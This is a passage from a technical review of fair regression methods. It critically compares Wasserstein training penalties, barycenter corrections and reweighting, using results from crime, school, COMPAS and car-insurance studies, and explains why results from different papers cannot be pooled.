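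At exact parity, the correction added 0.013 to the error of the random forest, close to the theoretical minimum increase for f\*. The average crime rate was 0.35 in one group and 0.13 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The W2 distance between the groups' values of f\* is at least the difference in averages, 0.22, so exact parity adds at least 0.25 × 0.22² ≈ 0.012 to the error of f\*. Another exactly fair method could therefore have had a much lower error only by predicting crime more accurately than the forest did.

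Some of the KS values in the table look too low. A test set from the school data contains about 195 students. In a sample that small, even a predictor that is exactly fair in the population will show a KS difference of about 0.12 between the two groups on average, unless many students share the same prediction. The table gives 0.02 to 0.04 for the barycenter correction. The correction may have used the test students' own features as its unlabeled sample, but the description of the experiments does not say where that sample came from. Using those features would match the groups almost perfectly among the test students without requiring their outcomes. The KS values would then overstate how fair the correction would be for new people.

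### A W2 penalty against a W2 correction

Shilova and colleagues compared OT-FairBoost, which adds a W2 penalty to gradient boosting, with a W2 correction based on the method of Le Gouic and colleagues. They used the crime data and grouped communities by whether at least 23% of residents were Black. Every method used LightGBM with the same search ranges for its standard hyperparameters, so the base models were closely matched.

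Of the 100 random configurations they tried for each method, they picked the one with the highest cross-validated value of

score = 0.75 × (100 − mean absolute error) + 0.25 × (100 − W2)

The results, with crime rates on a scale from 0 to 100 and KS in percentage points, were:

| Method | Mean absolute error | W2 | KS | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 9.0 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 1.1 | 67.0 ± 4.0 | 85.6 ± 0.5 |
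| OT-FairBoost | 13.3 ± 1.2 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 9.7 ± 3.9 | 89.7 ± 0.9 |
| W2 correction | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 1.4 ± 0.5 | 5.9 ± 2.1 | 89.1 ± 0.6 |
| W1 correction | 17.9 ± 0.7 | 1.6 ± 0.1 | 75.8 ± 4.0 | 86.2 ± 0.5 |

Shilova and colleagues conclude that OT-FairBoost achieves the better trade-off. The two W2 methods left the same W2 gap, so their relaxation levels were equal on that measure, and the 0.6-point lead comes almost entirely from the difference of 0.7 in absolute error. This difference is smaller than the variation in either method's results and comes from five folds of one small dataset. Shilova and colleagues also appear to have chosen the best configurations on the same folds that they report. Choosing the best of 100 configurations this way makes all methods look better than they are, especially those whose results vary widely.

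The score itself is questionable because the W1 correction scored higher than the uncorrected model despite doubling its error and raising its KS distance. The W1 correction probably gave nearly the same prediction to everyone, with a small but consistent difference between the groups, which produces a low W2 and a high KS. If KS replaces W2 in the formula, the W2 correction beats OT-FairBoost by 88.0 to 87.6, although a search based on KS might have picked other configurations.

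However, the difference in KS is not good evidence that the correction is fairer. Each test fold has about 400 communities, and even an exactly fair predictor would have a KS of about 9 points in a sample of that size. OT-FairBoost's 9.7 is close to this, while the correction's 5.9 is lower than an exactly fair predictor would normally get. The method of Le Gouic and colleagues corrects a fixed batch of people, so it may have matched the test communities to each other.

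Using absolute error may also have affected the result, because the W2 correction is designed for squared error. The correction uses averages, and when a few communities have very high crime rates, these can differ a good deal from the medians that suit absolute error. A comparison by squared error might or might not have given the same result.

OT-FairBoost's main advantage is that it does not use the group label at prediction, while the correction does. Enforcing parity usually reduces accuracy more without the label, so matching a group-aware correction is a good result. It would be less impressive if the features still included the share of Black residents, because the model could then infer each community's group exactly.

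OT-FairBoost also scored higher than the W2 correction in classification. Its lead in predicting high incomes in Tennessee was small with sex as the sensitive attribute (81.4 ± 0.9 against 80.7 ± 0.7) and clearer with several ethnic groups (81.2 ± 0.6 against 79.0 ± 0.7). On a million job advertisements, its lead was again within the margin of error.

### Reweighting people instead of moving predictions

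Chakraborty, Bhattacharya and Pati (2024), in *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions*, also compared a Wasserstein constraint inside the model with a correction in a separate step. They fit a separate linear model to each group and give each person in group B a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The in-model version chooses the coefficients and weights together to minimize

average loss in A + weighted loss in B + (1 − λ) W2² + λ Σ w log w

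W2 is the distance between A's predictions and the weighted predictions in B, and the last term penalizes uneven weights. The two-step version first fits both models without weights, then keeps them fixed and finds the weights that minimize the last two terms.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran both versions on two small datasets. One had clinical interviews with 107 people, for whom they predicted a depression score from 0 to 27 using 17 features of the person's voice, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The other was a sample of 200 defendants from the COMPAS data, half of them African-American, for whom they predicted a recidivism score. With λ = 0, the W2 values were:

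| Data | No constraint | Two-step | In-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 19.32 | 2.24 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

These figures are probably squared distances, because a typical gap of 19 points would be implausible on a 27-point scale. If so, the typical gaps in the interview data are about 4.4, 1.5 and 0.9 points.

The in-model version reduced the distance further on both datasets, as expected, because it can change the coefficients as well as the weights. But the paper reports no prediction errors, so we can't tell how much accuracy was lost. The distances it reports are also for the same people used to fit the models. A linear model with 17 features and separate coefficients for each sex can fit a good deal of noise in data on only 107 people.

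A more basic problem is that reweighting can reduce the distance without changing anyone's prediction. In group B of the running example, if we give the person with 14 a weight of two thirds, the person with 30 one third and the person with 46 zero, W2² falls from 124 to about 17, although all six people keep the same scores. With λ = 0, nothing discourages such weights. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest using a weighted density estimate to derive fair predictions for new people in the reweighted group, but the distances in the table are for the weighted sample, not for those predictions. We can therefore learn little from these results about whether a Wasserstein penalty in training works better than correcting the predictions themselves.

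### Insurance premiums

Insurance is a natural test for fair regression because insurers base prices largely on a prediction of each customer's expected claim costs. Insurance researchers discuss pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), for example, describes a representative method for each, with adversarial training as the in-processing method.

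Boonen, Fan and Quan (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, compared several methods on two car insurance datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They used both generalized linear models, the traditional choice in insurance, and XGBoost, a boosting program. Their measure of parity was the ratio of women's average premium to men's. These are the XGBoost results for the larger dataset, which has 100,000 policies:

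| Method | Root-mean-square error | Premium ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All features, including gender | 459.10 | 0.743 |
| Gender removed | 462.37 | 0.892 |
| Average of the premiums for both genders | 461.30 | 0.885 |
| Barycenter correction | 461.32 | 0.889 |
| Orthogonal features | 465.78 | 0.946 |
| Adjusted claims | 462.90 | 0.886 |
| Ensemble of the last two | 462.71 | 0.936 |

The orthogonal method replaces each feature with the part that gender does not linearly predict. The claims method trains on the average of each person's actual claims and an estimate of what those claims would have been if the person were the other gender.

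The barycenter result is odd because the correction should give men and women the same distribution of premiums, and therefore nearly equal averages. Sampling error is unlikely to explain an 11% difference in a dataset this large. Boonen and colleagues explain that the method does not change how the model depends on proxies for gender, but the rank correction works with any base model. The result more likely reflects how they implemented the correction, or a mismatch between the data they fitted it on and the data they tested it on. They also write that removing gender pushed the ratio above 1 on this dataset, but their table gives 0.892, so the table may list the inverse when women pay more.

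If we take the figures at face value, the orthogonal method had a smaller gap but a higher error than the barycenter correction, so neither was better on both measures. The orthogonal method needs a new customer's gender to calculate the adjusted features, although Boonen and colleagues describe its predictions as gender-free. The errors in the table differ by only 1.5%, because most of the variation in claims is unpredictable. Fairness therefore seems to add little error under any method, even though it can greatly change what individual customers pay. Under several of the methods, young women paid more than their expected cost and young men paid less.

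The study's only in-processing method is a neural network with two outputs, one for the real person and one for a counterfactual version of them with the other gender. Training penalizes the squared difference between the two outputs. Because this method aims for counterfactual fairness, the study does not compare in-processing with post-processing for demographic parity.

### Comparisons within one stage

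Some recent studies control the comparison better but test only one stage. Generali Lince and colleagues traced every correction from the same uncorrected model to its strictest setting, which the 2020 benchmark did not do. Corrections with a W2 penalty gave a better trade-off than corrections with a total variation (TV) penalty, even when unfairness was measured by TV, so a method's objective alone is not enough reason to choose it. In theory, the TV penalty should give the better trade-off on its own measure, but with estimated models, merging predictions exactly may be harder than moving them all a little.

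FRAPPÉ is the method in that study most like in-processing, because it trains its correction with a fairness penalty. Generali Lince and colleagues attribute its high error and incomplete parity to unstable optimization. Training a whole model with a fairness penalty could also be unstable, but they did not test this.

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) compared in-processing training penalties with one another. Its criterion is weak parity, which requires equal average predictions. It measures violations by the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive attribute. In the running example, the groups' averages are 20 and 30, so the variance is 25. The measure also works for continuous attributes, such as a person's age or the percentage of a community's residents in each ethnic group.

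Their method trains a second neural network to predict the main model's output from the sensitive attributes alone. Call this prediction h(a) and its overall average μ. The gradient of the penalty is then

2 × average of (h(a) − μ) × (derivative of the prediction with respect to the parameters)

Training therefore lowers predictions for people whose attributes are associated with above-average predictions and raises the others. The second network must be updated as the main model changes, so the algorithm alternates between training the two. One version uses this formula directly, and another differentiates through several training steps of the second network.

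Petrulionyte and colleagues tested both versions on 21 partly synthetic datasets and on the crime data, with ten continuous demographic attributes. They report trade-offs as good as or better than those of four other methods: an adversary, the HSIC penalty, a penalty on how well a linear model predicts the output from the attributes, and a penalty based on kernel smoothing.

All methods used the same data splits and the same procedure for choosing settings. The competing methods had more labeled data for training their predictors, since the new methods set some aside for the second network. In other respects the comparison favored the new methods. They minimize the same quantity that the study uses to choose settings and measure fairness, while the adversary and HSIC aim at full independence, a stricter goal. The kernel smoothing method would have needed a grid of about 3.6 trillion points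 for ten attributes, so Petrulionyte and colleagues compressed the attributes to two dimensions for it.

The study did not include the barycenter correction. With ten continuous attributes, there are no groups within which to rank people, so using the correction would first require dividing the communities into groups. For such problems, in-processing may be more practical, regardless of its accuracy-fairness trade-off.

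### Why the results cannot be pooled

With so few direct tests, it is tempting to combine results from different papers. Most of them use the Communities and Crime data, but they define the sensitive attribute differently:

| Study | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|
| Chzhen and colleagues | Share of Black residents, in groups of 970 and 1,024 communities |
| *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* | Share of African-American residents, in groups of 962 and 1,032 |
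| Shilova and colleagues | Share of Black residents at least 23%, or lower |
| Generali Lince and colleagues | White majority, or not |
| Petrulionyte and colleagues | Ten continuous attributes |

How the groups are defined changes their sizes and how far apart they are, which changes how much accuracy is lost by requiring exact parity. Two equally good methods can therefore show very different losses when they are tested with different group definitions.

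The papers also measure error differently. Shilova and colleagues report absolute errors, and Feng and colleagues use losses for quantiles and counts. On the law school data, predicting a constant gives a mean squared error of 0.010 in Generali Lince and colleagues' version, but the best model in the 2020 benchmark has an error of 0.040, so the two papers evidently scale grades differently.

The studies also differ in which data they use to fit the correction. Feng and colleagues fit the base model and the correction on the same training data to make the most of small samples, although their theory assumes separate samples. If the base model overfits, this can leave part of the gap in new data. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* plots error and KS against the relaxation level on the law and crime data and on house prices in 20,640 Californian districts. Such curves show how one method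 responds to a stricter requirement, but they can be compared across papers only if the papers used the same groups, outcome scale and data splits.
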